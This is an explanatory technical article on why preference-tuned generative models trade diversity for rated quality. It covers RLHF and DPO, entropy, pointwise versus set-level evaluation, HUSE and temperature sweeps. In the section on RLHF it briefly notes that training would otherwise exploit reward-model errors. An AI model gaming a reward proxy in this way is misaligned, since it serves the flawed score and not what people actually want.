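# The trade-off between quality and diversity in aligned generative models

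## What is being traded: quality, diversity and the frontier

Developers of chat assistants and other generative models usually train them, at a late stage, on human judgments about which outputs are better. After this training, people tend to rate the outputs more highly, but the outputs also tend to be more alike. Researchers call this the trade-off between quality and diversity. It is an open question whether better outputs must be more alike, although the name suggests that they must. The word "trade-off" obscures this question because it covers claims of very different strength.

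*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a model for a summer trip destination in the US. When asked repeatedly, a model without alignment training may name many different places, while its aligned counterpart often names the same one.

### Outputs as draws from a distribution

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and draws one according to these probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer y gives the probability of the whole answer to the prompt x, written π(y|x). A generator therefore defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, and the user sees a single draw from it. Image generators do the same with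 pictures instead of text. In reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards, this distribution is called the policy.

Two quantities describe such distributions. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution p is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

The sum runs over all outputs, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of outputs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far p departs from another distribution q, and is zero only when the two are equal:

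KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

Suppose a model can name only four destinations and gives each a probability of 25%. Its entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and its effective number of outputs is four. After tuning, the first destination has a probability of 85% and the other three have 5% each. The entropy falls to 0.59 nats and the effective number of outputs to 1.8, although all four destinations are still possible. The KL divergence of the tuned distribution from the original is 0.80 nats. In the opposite direction it is 0.90 nats, because the average uses the original probabilities, which give more weight to the three destinations that tuning made unlikely.

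### From base model to aligned model

A base model has learnt only to predict its training text, so it continues a prompt instead of answering it. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, gives only the name and the dates in office.

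The classic recipe for turning a pretrained model into an aligned one dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and has three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers continue next-token training on prompts paired with good answers. About ten thousand examples were enough at the time.

In the second stage people compare two outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one. From these comparisons a reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, learns to score outputs so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice:

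P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]))

If two outputs have equal scores, people should be equally likely to choose either one, and if the scores differ by one, they should choose the higher-scoring output about 73% of the time. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them.

The third stage is the reinforcement learning that gives the method its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards those that score well. Left alone, this process would exploit the errors of the reward model, which is only a proxy for what people want. The training objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning:

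average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains directly on the pairs of outputs, raising the probability of the chosen output against that of the rejected one, both measured relative to the reference model. "Preference tuning" refers to both methods. An aligned model is a base model that has undergone instruction tuning, preference tuning or training on other rewards.

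For a given reward, the policy that maximizes this objective has a known form, which Lambert derives in full. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024), an early controlled measurement of how RLHF affects diversity, uses a β of 0.05. At that value, if the four destinations start out equally likely and the first has a reward advantage of just 0.14, its probability rises to 85% and the others fall to 5% each. By the formula for human choices, an advantage of 0.14 means that people pick the first destination over any one of the others 53.5% of the time. At the exact optimum, then, even a slight preference is enough to remove most of the variety. Real training may not reach that optimum, but the calculation makes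 it unsurprising that diversity falls.

### What counts as quality, and what counts as diversity

Quality means how good individual outputs are. Ratings may come from a person, a reward model, another language model or a correctness check, but they are always pointwise, meaning that each output is rated without regard to what else the model produces. A model's quality on a prompt is the average rating of its outputs. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) uses a binary rating of good or bad, so quality is the total probability that the policy places on good outputs.

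Diversity is measured over a set of outputs and depends on how they differ from one another. Entropy is the cleanest candidate for this measure, and the same paper adopts it. For text, however, entropy can rise with changes in wording that don't change the meaning. A model that alternates between "Visit Yellowstone" and "Go to Yellowstone" has more entropy than one that repeats the first, but a traveller learns nothing more from it.

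Most experiments measure diversity by drawing a handful of outputs and comparing them. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) separately compute lexical diversity from overlapping word sequences and semantic diversity from the distance between numerical representations of the sentences' meaning. Wang and colleagues group outputs with equivalent meaning into clusters and count the clusters.

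Some of these measures match human judgment better than others. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, asked annotators whether a user would find two responses meaningfully different. Over 105 pairs, vocabulary-based scores correlated with the majority verdict at roughly 0.65, and embedding-based scores at roughly 0.8. Language models told what counts as a difference for each task reached 0.9 or more. The study was small, with 22 annotators in two groups, and it left out mathematics. Still, it gives good reason to check whether any reported gain in diversity reflects different ideas or only different wording.

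Diversity can be measured per input or across inputs. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts. Per-input diversity is the average diversity within each set of 16. Across-input diversity is the diversity of a collection of 500 outputs, one from each prompt. A model that had only one poem for each of 500 subjects could score very well on across-input diversity but would have no per-input diversity. In their summarization experiments, RLHF lowered per-input diversity much more than across-input diversity. Below, "diversity" means variety among repeated outputs to the same prompt unless otherwise stated.

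### The frontier

A hypothetical plot shows diversity on the horizontal axis, measured as the number of distinct answers in ten attempts, and quality on the vertical axis, measured as an average rating out of ten. Model A, a base model, gives eight distinct answers with an average rating of 4. Model B, its aligned version, gives three distinct answers with an average rating of 8, so neither model is better on both measures.

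Raising Model B's sampling temperature flattens the probabilities of the next token, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent. Model B then gives five distinct answers and gets a rating of 5. At a still higher temperature, it gives seven distinct answers and gets a rating of 2. These points form a curve that slopes down to the right, and changing the temperature moves the model along it.

Model C, trained by a different method, has five distinct answers and a rating of 7. It matches the heated Model B in diversity and exceeds it in quality by two points. This is outward movement, a gain in one property with no loss in the other. The frontier consists of the combinations of quality and diversity that no available alternative beats in this way. Here it runs through A, C and B at its original temperature, and the heated versions of B lie inside it.

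Real comparisons take the same form. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) plots one curve for a baseline model and another for a model trained with a method called DQO, varying either the sampling temperature or the number of training steps. Across the temperatures tested, the DQO curve lies above and to the right of the baseline's. The paper calls each curve a Pareto frontier, the economics term for a set of combinations that cannot improve on one measure without getting worse on another, but Wang and colleagues reserve the term for the best trade-offs that any method could reach. A plotted frontier includes only models that someone has built, so the region beyond it may be unreachable or merely unexplored.

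### Three claims under one word

When researchers describe a trade-off, they may be reporting an observation that aligned models score higher and vary less than their base models. Wang and colleagues drew ten outputs per prompt from Llama-3-8B, a base model, on open-ended requests from real conversations, and found 8.13 clusters of meaning and an average reward of 1.28. For the aligned version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they found 2.58 clusters and an average reward of 7.62. The contrast is clear, but their statement that quality rose 5.95 times means little, because that ratio depends on where the reward scale has its zero.

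The contrast has exceptions. Sumita and colleagues found that the aligned version of Qwen 2.5, a model of about seven billion parameters, scored below its base model in translation and summarization. They attribute this to their prompts, which lacked the chat formatting that aligned models normally receive.

A second claim is that changing a setting raises either quality or diversity and lowers the other. Temperature is the standard example. Sumita and colleagues varied it from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2, and diversity generally rose across the whole range. Quality hardly changed up to 1.0 and fell sharply beyond it, so the trade-off appeared mainly at temperatures above 1.0.

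The strongest claim is that no model could have more of both quality and diversity. It is the only claim on which higher quality necessarily requires giving up diversity. Comparing two existing models doesn't show what a differently trained model could do, and neither does varying a setting, which traces only one curve.

Suppose a prompt has ten possible answers, four of them good, and quality is measured as the probability a model puts on good answers. A model that always gives the same good answer has perfect quality and an effective number of one. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the four good answers also has perfect quality, with an effective number of four. Diversity conflicts with quality only above an effective number of four, because any further spread must put probability on bad answers. At maximum diversity, when the model gives all ten answers equally often, quality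 is 40%.

Low diversity alone does not show where an aligned model sits relative to the frontier. The model may have lost only the bad answers it had to lose to improve quality, or it may have lost good ones as well. A yes-or-no reward does not discourage the loss of good answers because, as *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* points out, standard policy-gradient training on such a reward optimizes only the quality term.

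Kirk and colleagues (2024) said it was unclear whether the tension they had measured was fundamental to RLHF or a deficiency of current methods. They suspected some of both, with a true frontier that existing methods had not reached.

### When variety is worth having

How much the trade-off matters depends on the task. A writer who asks for ten story ideas wants them to differ from one another. Kirk and colleagues say diversity also matters for red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a system misbehave, and for rejection sampling, which generates many candidates and keeps the best.

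Diversity also helps on hard problems with checkable answers. Suppose two models each solve 20% of a set of problems at the first attempt. The first always repeats its answer to a given problem, so it still solves 20% after ten attempts. The second has an independent 20% chance of solving each problem at every attempt, so it solves about 89% after ten. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* therefore treats a higher pass@n, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds, as a sign of greater diversity.

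In summarization and translation, by contrast, outputs must stay faithful to a source, so large differences in content are more likely to be errors. Jain and colleagues sort tasks into eight types, which differ in the kind of variety that is useful. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many right answers. "How many divisors does 196 have?" has one answer but several ways of reaching it. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one short answer and allows no useful variety. The researchers argue that the apparent trade-off may come partly from measuring quality and diversity the same way for every task. If a benchmark credits a model for varying its answer to the last question, it will record a gain in diversity and a loss in quality because of how it scores diversity, even though the task allows no useful variety.

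## Why ratings of single outputs cannot detect lost diversity

A pointwise rating gives each output y a fixed score q(y). For a model with output distribution p, the average rating is:

J(p) = Σ p(y) q(y)

This formula is linear in p because each probability appears once, multiplied by a fixed number. Moving one percentage point of probability from output A to output B changes J by 0.01 × (q(B) − q(A)), whether B was rare or already made up 98% of the model's outputs. Moving probability to a higher-rated output therefore always raises J, and a model that always returns its highest-rated output gets the maximum.

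Suppose one model tells ten different jokes equally often, and raters give each a 7. A second model tells the same joke every time, and raters give it a 7.5. The second model gets the higher average, although its effective number of outputs is one and the first model's is ten. If the repeated joke had also earned a 7, the models would tie. Collecting more ratings would make the averages more precise but wouldn't change which is higher. Asking raters to reward originality might raise q(y) for an unfamiliar joke, but a model would still maximize its average rating by always telling the highest-rated joke.

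Only a set-level score, one that depends on at least two outputs at once, can reflect the difference. A simple example is the average rating plus λ times the chance that two independent draws differ, which is 1 − Σ p(y)². That chance is 0.9 for the ten-joke model and zero for the other, so the ten-joke model wins once λ exceeds about 0.56. The right λ depends on how much the user values variety, which cannot be inferred from ratings of single jokes.

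### Win rates, and raters who remember

Many evaluations ask raters which of two outputs is better. The rater sees one output from each model for the same prompt, and a model's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins. If w(y,z) is the probability that raters prefer y to z, the win rate of model p against an opponent r is:

W(p,r) = Σ p(y) [Σ r(z) w(y,z)]

The term in brackets is the chance that y beats a random output from the opponent. Against a given opponent, this chance is a fixed number for each y, like q(y), so the win rate is also linear in p. If raters prefer the repeated joke to each of the other ten 60% of the time, the model that repeats it wins 60% of the comparisons.

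Circular preferences complicate this a little. If raters always prefer joke A to B, B to C and C to A, a model that always tells A loses every comparison with a model that always tells C. A model that tells the three equally often wins as often as it loses against any opponent that tells only these jokes. Variety therefore protects a model when its opponent isn't known in advance. But against any fixed opponent, some single joke does at least as well as any mix.

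Raters who see one output for each of many prompts can notice repetition across prompts, such as the same opening line in stories on different subjects, but not repetition within a prompt. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) prints three stories that an aligned Llama model wrote for one prompt, about the only person who remembers yesterday. In all three, the narrator wakes to an eerie silence. A rater who saw only one would have no reason to object. In the summarization experiments of Kirk and colleagues, RLHF reduced variety within prompts much more than across them, so raters who saw one summary per prompt would have missed most of the loss.

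Ratings of single outputs can reflect lost diversity if the same rater sees a prompt more than once and remembers earlier outputs. Suppose raters take two points off any joke they have already heard, and each model tells ten jokes. The model that always tells the same joke gets 7.5 once and 5.5 nine times, an average of 5.7. The other model, drawing at random from its ten jokes, repeats itself about 3.5 times on average and scores 6.3, so it now wins. However, these ratings are no longer pointwise, because each depends on what the rater saw before. An evaluation that shows each rater a prompt only once never applies the penalty.

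Even looking at many outputs may not be enough. *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023) describes five users who browsed large collections of generated images with a visual tool, looking for mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image. Four found concrete cases by opening the clusters with the lowest recall, an automatic measure of how much of the real data the model covers. One user didn't recognize a cluster that showed mode collapse, and another never opened it. Five people are too few to estimate a detection rate, but those who succeeded used a statistic to decide where to look. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) is an earlier survey covering generative adversarial networks (GANs), the image generators that preceded diffusion models. It warns that visual inspection doesn't reveal missing modes, and adds that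 dropping modes generally improves the look of the samples, because the model can concentrate on a few typical images.

### HUSE: adding the model's own probabilities

*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) considers a classifier that guesses whether a sentence comes from the model or from a reference distribution, usually human writing. Both sources are equally likely, and the paper defines L* as twice the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. L* is 1 if the two distributions are identical, since no classifier can then do better than chance, and 0 if they have no sentences in common. Poor quality lowers L* because the classifier can recognize bad sentences as the model's. Lost diversity also lowers it, because sentences that the model never generates must come from the reference.

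Human judges are bad at detecting lost diversity because they don't know how often the model produces a given sentence. Suppose the reference consists of ten jokes, each with a probability of 10%, and the model always tells the first one. Every joke the judge sees is a good human joke, so the judge is wrong half the time, as with a perfect copy of the reference. A classifier given the model's probabilities would attribute the first joke to the model and the other nine to the reference. It would be wrong only when the reference supplied the first joke, which happens in 5% of rounds, so L*, which is twice the error rate, would be 0.1.

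This ideal classifier needs two numbers for each sentence: its probability under the reference and its probability under the model. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the sentence came from the reference is p_ref / (p_ref + p_model), so the best guess is whichever source gives it the higher probability. The model supplies p_model directly. Nobody knows p_ref, so 20 crowdworkers rated how typical each sentence was, and their average rating was used in its place. On short Reddit comments, this average had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of the sentence's actual frequency.

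Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation (HUSE) gives each sentence two coordinates: its average typicality, and its log probability under the model divided by its length. A classifier guesses the source of each sentence from its 16 nearest neighbours, and HUSE is twice the resulting error rate. Since extra information can't hurt an ideal classifier:

score from human judgments alone ≥ HUSE ≥ L*

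HUSE is therefore an upper bound on L*. A low value shows that the model differs from the reference, but a high value doesn't prove that they match. HUSE-Q measures quality and is computed from human judgments alone. HUSE-D measures diversity and equals 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q, so it falls when the model's probabilities reveal differences that human judges missed.

For most combinations of task and sampling method, the researchers collected judgments on 100 reference sentences and 100 model sentences. Each task required a single sentence.

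| Task | Method | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | temperature 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Summarization | temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Chit-chat dialogue | temperature 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Chit-chat dialogue | temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Story endings | temperature 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Story endings | retrieval from training data | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
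| News sentences | temperature 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

(For news sentences the paper prints a HUSE-D of 1.02, but its own formula gives 0.98.)

Lowering the temperature of the summarization model raises its score from human judges from 0.58 to 0.92, but it halves HUSE, which measures how hard the model is to tell apart from human writers. For example, one story in the data reports that the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, had fired their president and general manager. The human headline said that the team had shaken up its "front office", while the model's headline used the job titles. Both headlines got a typicality rating of 4.3, so the ratings did not reveal that the model had almost no chance of producing the human headline at temperature 0.7.

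Hashimoto and colleagues also found that sampling at temperature 1.0 was always diverse, and concluded that human evaluation is adequate for systems that sample this way. That was reasonable for their models, which had learnt only to predict text. Preference tuning changes the model's output distribution, so an aligned model may lack diversity even at temperature 1.0. HUSE is also hard to use in practice because it requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers don't release in full, and about 20 raters per sentence when the model's text is hard to distinguish from human writing.

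### What people can see in a set

The more direct remedy is to show raters several outputs at once, although Hashimoto and colleagues dismissed this as expensive. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether people can judge diversity reliably, which had been an open question. They created sets of story endings, replies to Reddit comments and completions of three-word prompts, controlling how diverse each set was, then checked how well each measure recovered the intended level.

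In their content test, crowdworkers wrote five responses to a prompt, making their content as different as possible. Each worker then picked one of their responses and rephrased it five times, which gave a second set with varied wording but the same meaning. For a prompt asking what someone had missed in the first 20 minutes, one set ranges from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?", while all five responses in another mean that nothing much happened. Each task had 200 sets, half of each kind, and ten other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5.

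People can detect content diversity when they see a whole set of outputs, and in 2020 they did it better than software. In a test where each set contained either five different ideas or five paraphrases, the average human rating, with the best possible cut-off, sorted 95% of the story sets correctly, 81% of the Reddit sets and 89% of the prompt completions. Counting distinct word sequences sorted 77%, 67% and 68% correctly, and the best measure based on a neural network sorted 90%, 79% and 82%. The test was fairly easy, however, and two versions of a real model may differ much less than these sets did.

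The ranking reversed in a second test, in which a language model produced sets of ten responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. The count of distinct word sequences correlated more strongly with temperature (0.76 to 0.91) than people's judgments did (0.69 to 0.81). Tevet and Berant infer that temperature mostly changes wording and has less effect on meaning. If so, people's correlation was lower partly because they were judging meaning and not only wording.

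In their pilot work, people also gave low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but badly written, so workers first rated the quality of one response and were then told to ignore quality. Sets of more than ten responses were too hard to judge. Results became stable only with about ten ratings per set and 200 sets. Asking about similarity one pair at a time cost three times as much as asking for a rating of the whole set, and the resulting ratings tracked temperature less well (0.74 against 0.81 for Reddit replies).

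### How far recent raters agree

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that agreement depends heavily on how precisely the question defines diversity. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) built pairs of image sets, knowing which set varied more in some attribute, such as the material of a chair. When the question didn't name the attribute, expert annotators gave the intended answer 30.0% of the time for sets of four images and 26.7% for sets of eight. Naming it raised these figures to 82.5% and 53.3%. Asking annotators to count the distinct values in each set before choosing raised the figure for sets of eight to 77.9%.

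The low figures are partly due to the scoring. A person who calls a set diverse because it shows many kinds of object is wrong only if the right answer concerns material alone. But people asked only to pick the more diverse set evidently choose their own meaning of "diverse". Using a specified attribute and counting, the researchers compared five image generators and found agreement above 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

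For text, a broader question produced weaker agreement. Sahu and colleagues showed annotators five stories from each of two systems side by side and asked which group was more diverse, better and more creative. On the 14 prompts that three annotators all judged, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (also 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.72 on creativity, 0.42 on diversity and −0.17 on quality, so the researchers dropped the human quality judgments. Their own system won 70.3% of the creativity comparisons and 57.4% of the diversity comparisons, but they mark only the creativity result as statistically significant. With 14 prompts, the kappas can't be very precise, but the negative one suggests that showing whole sets can make quality harder to judge. Set-level judgments may therefore have to supplement pointwise ratings rather than replace them.

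Judgments of pairs give similar results. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), annotators with engineering backgrounds judged whether two correct solutions to a mathematics problem used the same approach, and agreed on 80% of 80 pairs. That is decent but not outstanding, since random yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time. Jain and colleagues asked annotators whether two responses differed meaningfully and report agreement scores between 0.74 and 1.00, depending on the task and instructions.

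Model judges are cheaper but have their own biases. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, asked GPT-4o which of two sets of sentences was more diverse. It chose the second set 87.0% of the time, even though they had shuffled the order. They then had it score each set separately from 1 to 5, five times, and compared the averages. On 70 pairs of sets, its choices now matched those of five trained annotators 80.6% of the time on average. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* also reports close agreement between people and a model judge, but on only 18 prompts, in a test of the paper's own training method.

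Diversity can also be measured without asking anyone to rate a whole set. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people and a model judge label single stories by genre, tone and style, and the diversity score depends on how many of the possible labels a collection covers. Although the raters see one story at a time, as in a pointwise rating, the method can detect repetition because it counts the different labels across the collection instead of averaging scores. On 100 stories, human annotators agreed with one another 91.6% of the time over all labels, including those for quality, and the judge agreed with them 89.9% of the time. Agreement between people was lower on genre, tone and style than on quality.

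*NoveltyBench* (2025) measures variety in language models by sorting a set of outputs into groups and counting the groups. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), it labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs as equivalent or different from a user's point of view, then trained a small model on 1,000 of them to do the sorting. This extends human judgment to new sets without new labelling, but the paper credits a single author with the annotation, so the score depends largely on one person's sense of what makes two answers different.

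### Leaderboards and reward models

A leaderboard that compares one output per model for each prompt ranks models by a linear score. A new model moves up if it repeats a slightly better answer, and its rank doesn't change if it loses nine of ten equally good answers. This follows from the formula, even when raters are careful. Using a reward model instead of people has the same problem, because it also scores one output at a time. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of Llama-3-8B with its aligned version, average reward alone would have shown only an improvement, but a separate count of meanings showed the loss of variety.

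Raters who produce training data for reward models see two outputs for the same prompt, so they can notice repetition, but they judge only which output is better and have no way to report it. If both outputs are the same joke, neither is better, and the reward model can't learn from the comparison whether repeating the joke was a fault. More data and more careful raters would bring the reward model's scores closer to q(y), but even a perfect estimate of q(y) contains no information about what else the policy produces. The KL penalty used in training is nonlinear and does favour some spread, but it preserves the reference model's variety whether or not anyone values it.

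## Temperature sweeps: comparing generators by curves instead of points

Scoring two models for both quality and diversity may not settle which is better. If one scores higher on quality and the other on diversity, one model may be better overall, or the two may differ only in effective temperature. Lowering the temperature requires no training, so a training method achieves little if it raises quality no more than a lower temperature would. A temperature sweep distinguishes these cases by measuring each model's quality and diversity at many temperatures and comparing the resulting curves.

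### The formula and the protocol

At each step a language model computes a number z_i, called a logit, for every token i in its vocabulary. At temperature T, the probability of token i is:

p_T(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities, and using any other temperature is equivalent to raising those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At T = 0.5 they become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 2 they become 47%, 33% and 19%. As T approaches zero, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches one. Applying temperature to each token generally gives a different result from sharpening the distribution over whole outputs.

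Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, proposed the sweep as a standard way to compare text generators. It works as follows:

1. Choose a range of temperatures wide enough for the models' diversity scores to overlap.
2. Draw the same number of outputs from each model at each temperature, using the same prompts if there are any.
3. Compute the quality and the diversity of each batch.
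4. Plot one point per batch, and join each model's points into a curve.
5. Compare the curves at equal diversity or at equal quality.

The last step doesn't match models by temperature, because the same temperature can affect different models differently. A model whose logits are all twice as large as another's behaves at T = 2 exactly as the other does at T = 1. Training can create such differences. Earlier work had suggested that a high temperature during GAN training would make samples more diverse, but Caccia and colleagues argued that the model would adapt to it and produce less diverse samples once trained. They trained 30 GANs that differed only in training temperature, and the results supported their argument.

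Suppose at T = 1 Model P has a quality of 7 and gives four distinct outputs in ten, while Model Q has a quality of 5 and gives six. Raising P's temperature until it also gives six distinct outputs might lower its quality to 6, still above Q's 5. If P has higher quality than Q at every level of diversity, its curve dominates Q's, and nobody who cares only about these two scores has a reason to use Q.

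Alternatively, raising P's temperature until it produces six distinct outputs might lower its quality to 3. If P still has higher quality than Q at four distinct outputs, the curves cross somewhere in between. P is then the better choice for a user who wants little variety, and Q for one who wants more. Similarly, if a new method's curve crosses the old method's, the new method is better on one side of the crossing and worse on the other. The original two points are compatible with either outcome.

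Caccia and colleagues also suggest reducing each curve to the area under it. This is convenient, but ranking generators by area can put one ahead of another even when their curves cross, so it can't replace looking at the curves.

### How a lower temperature beat the language GANs

Ordinary next-token training is also called maximum-likelihood training because it makes the training text as probable as possible under the model. During training, the model predicts the next word of real text, but in use it has to continue its own words, including any mistakes. Many researchers blamed this mismatch, known as exposure bias, for incoherent output. In the late 2010s they turned to GANs, in which a generator learns from its own samples. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to tell these samples from real text, and the generator is trained to produce samples that the discriminator mistakes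 for real text.

A popular test used artificial data from a small neural network with random weights, called the oracle. Since the oracle gives a probability for any sequence, researchers could measure quality exactly, as the average negative log-likelihood of a model's samples under the oracle. Caccia and colleagues set the published GAN scores beside those of a likelihood-trained model at three temperatures:

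| Model | Negative log-likelihood under the oracle (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Likelihood-trained, temperature 1.0 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood-trained, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood-trained, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The likelihood-trained model scores worse than every GAN at temperature 1.0 but better than all of them at 0.4, with no further training. It scores best at 0.001, where it repeats a single sequence, because the test ignores diversity, as does any rating that judges samples one at a time.

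The researchers then added a measure of diversity, the negative log-likelihood that each generator assigns to fresh data from the oracle. Across the sweep, the likelihood-trained model beat SeqGAN, LeakGAN and a stronger GAN that the researchers built themselves at every level of diversity. Only cooperative training, which uses no reinforcement learning and has a somewhat similar objective, did about as well.

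The experiments on real news sentences measured quality with BLEU-5, which reflects how many of a sample's word sequences, up to five words long, also occur in real text. Self-BLEU-5 makes the same comparison with the model's other samples, so a lower value means more diversity. LeakGAN had a BLEU-5 of 0.27 and a Self-BLEU-5 of 0.51. At temperature 0.8, the likelihood-trained model had 0.32 and 0.41, which is better on both. SeqGAN, at 0.09 and 0.27, had much lower quality but more diversity, so comparing those two points doesn't show which model is better. The full curve shows that the likelihood-trained model was ahead of all the GANs across the range.

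Caccia and colleagues got this result even though they tuned their own GAN more heavily, trying 300 configurations of it on each dataset and 50 of the likelihood-trained model. They also saw the generator's entropy drop sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Several years of reported gains in quality may therefore have come largely from narrower distributions, which lowering the temperature produces more easily.

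### A partial dissent, and the choice of axes

Most language GANs began from a likelihood-trained model and changed it only a little. In *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) introduced ScratchGAN, which had no such starting point and learnt from the discriminator alone. It was helped by very large batches and a reward for every word instead of one per sentence.

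The ScratchGAN paper also reports temperature sweeps, with mixed results. ScratchGAN did slightly better than the likelihood-trained model across temperatures on the Fréchet embedding distance, which compares the overall distribution of sentence embeddings in generated and real text. But another pair of scores suggested that the likelihood-trained model was more diverse. One measures how probable the samples are under a language model trained on real text, and the other measures how probable real text is under a language model trained on the samples. The likelihood-trained model also had a far better perplexity on real news sentences, 42 against 154, where lower means that the model assigns real text a higher probability.

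Each of these measures favours one side. The researchers chose their best models by Fréchet distance, which gave ScratchGAN an advantage on that measure. Perplexity favours likelihood training, which minimizes it, and the researchers point out that the language-model scores may favour language models for a similar reason. The Fréchet distance also combines quality and diversity in one number, so plotting it against temperature doesn't show which of the two changed. Caccia and colleagues cite the ScratchGAN paper as independent confirmation of their own result, but that paper describes the two kinds of training as comparable. The evidence fits a near tie on one measure and a clear lead for likelihood training on the others.

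The same paper shows that a pair of axes can mislead badly. A simple statistical model that predicts each word from only the previous four had a BLEU-5 of 20.67 and a Self-BLEU-5 of 19.73, on a scale of 0 to 100. Real training text had 20.73 on both. By these scores, the model nearly matches human writing in quality and slightly exceeds it in diversity, yet its sentences are very poor. Sweeping the temperature would not have exposed the problem, because every point on the curve would have relied on the same two scores.

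### Why some diversity scores fall again at high temperature

Raising the temperature always raises the entropy of the next-token distribution, unless all the tokens are already equally likely. But some diversity scores rise and then fall as the temperature increases, because they measure how well a model covers good or real text, not just how much its outputs differ.

The oracle experiment measures diversity by the average negative log-likelihood a model assigns to people's answers, and a lower score counts as more diverse. In a simple example, a question has ten possible answers, but people give only four of them, each equally often. A model that gives one of the four 85% of the time and each of the other three 5% of the time scores 2.29. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the four scores 1.39. A model that spreads it evenly over all ten has the highest entropy of the three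 but scores 2.30, about as badly as the first, because it puts 60% of its probability on answers that nobody gives, which leaves less for the answers people do give.

Training a language model on the samples and testing it on real text has the same property, since a model trained on gibberish learns little about real text. Caccia and colleagues therefore label this score "diversity+quality". Measures that count only correct answers fall when few correct answers remain. Human ratings can also fall, since bad writing lowered them in Tevet and Berant's pilot work. Embedding-based scores may drop because a model that represents sentence meaning may place different pieces of nonsense close together.

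On a plot with such a score, the curve bends back at high temperature. Every temperature beyond the bend is worse on both axes than some lower one, so nobody would choose it, and beating it doesn't show that a new method is an improvement.

### Sweeping top-k and top-p

Top-k and top-p sampling, like temperature, have settings that move a model along a curve. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities. Lowering k or p reduces diversity.

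In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) compared these samplers at equal entropy. They had GPT-2, a base model with 774 million parameters, continue 48 text openings by exactly 30 tokens, using five settings for each sampler. A pool of 146 crowdworkers rated nearly 10,000 continuations. Over a wide range of entropy, the samplers produced text of about the same quality. They differed only at low entropy, where top-p did best, followed by top-k, then temperature. Comparing them at only one low-entropy setting would have produced a ranking that doesn't hold for most of the curve.

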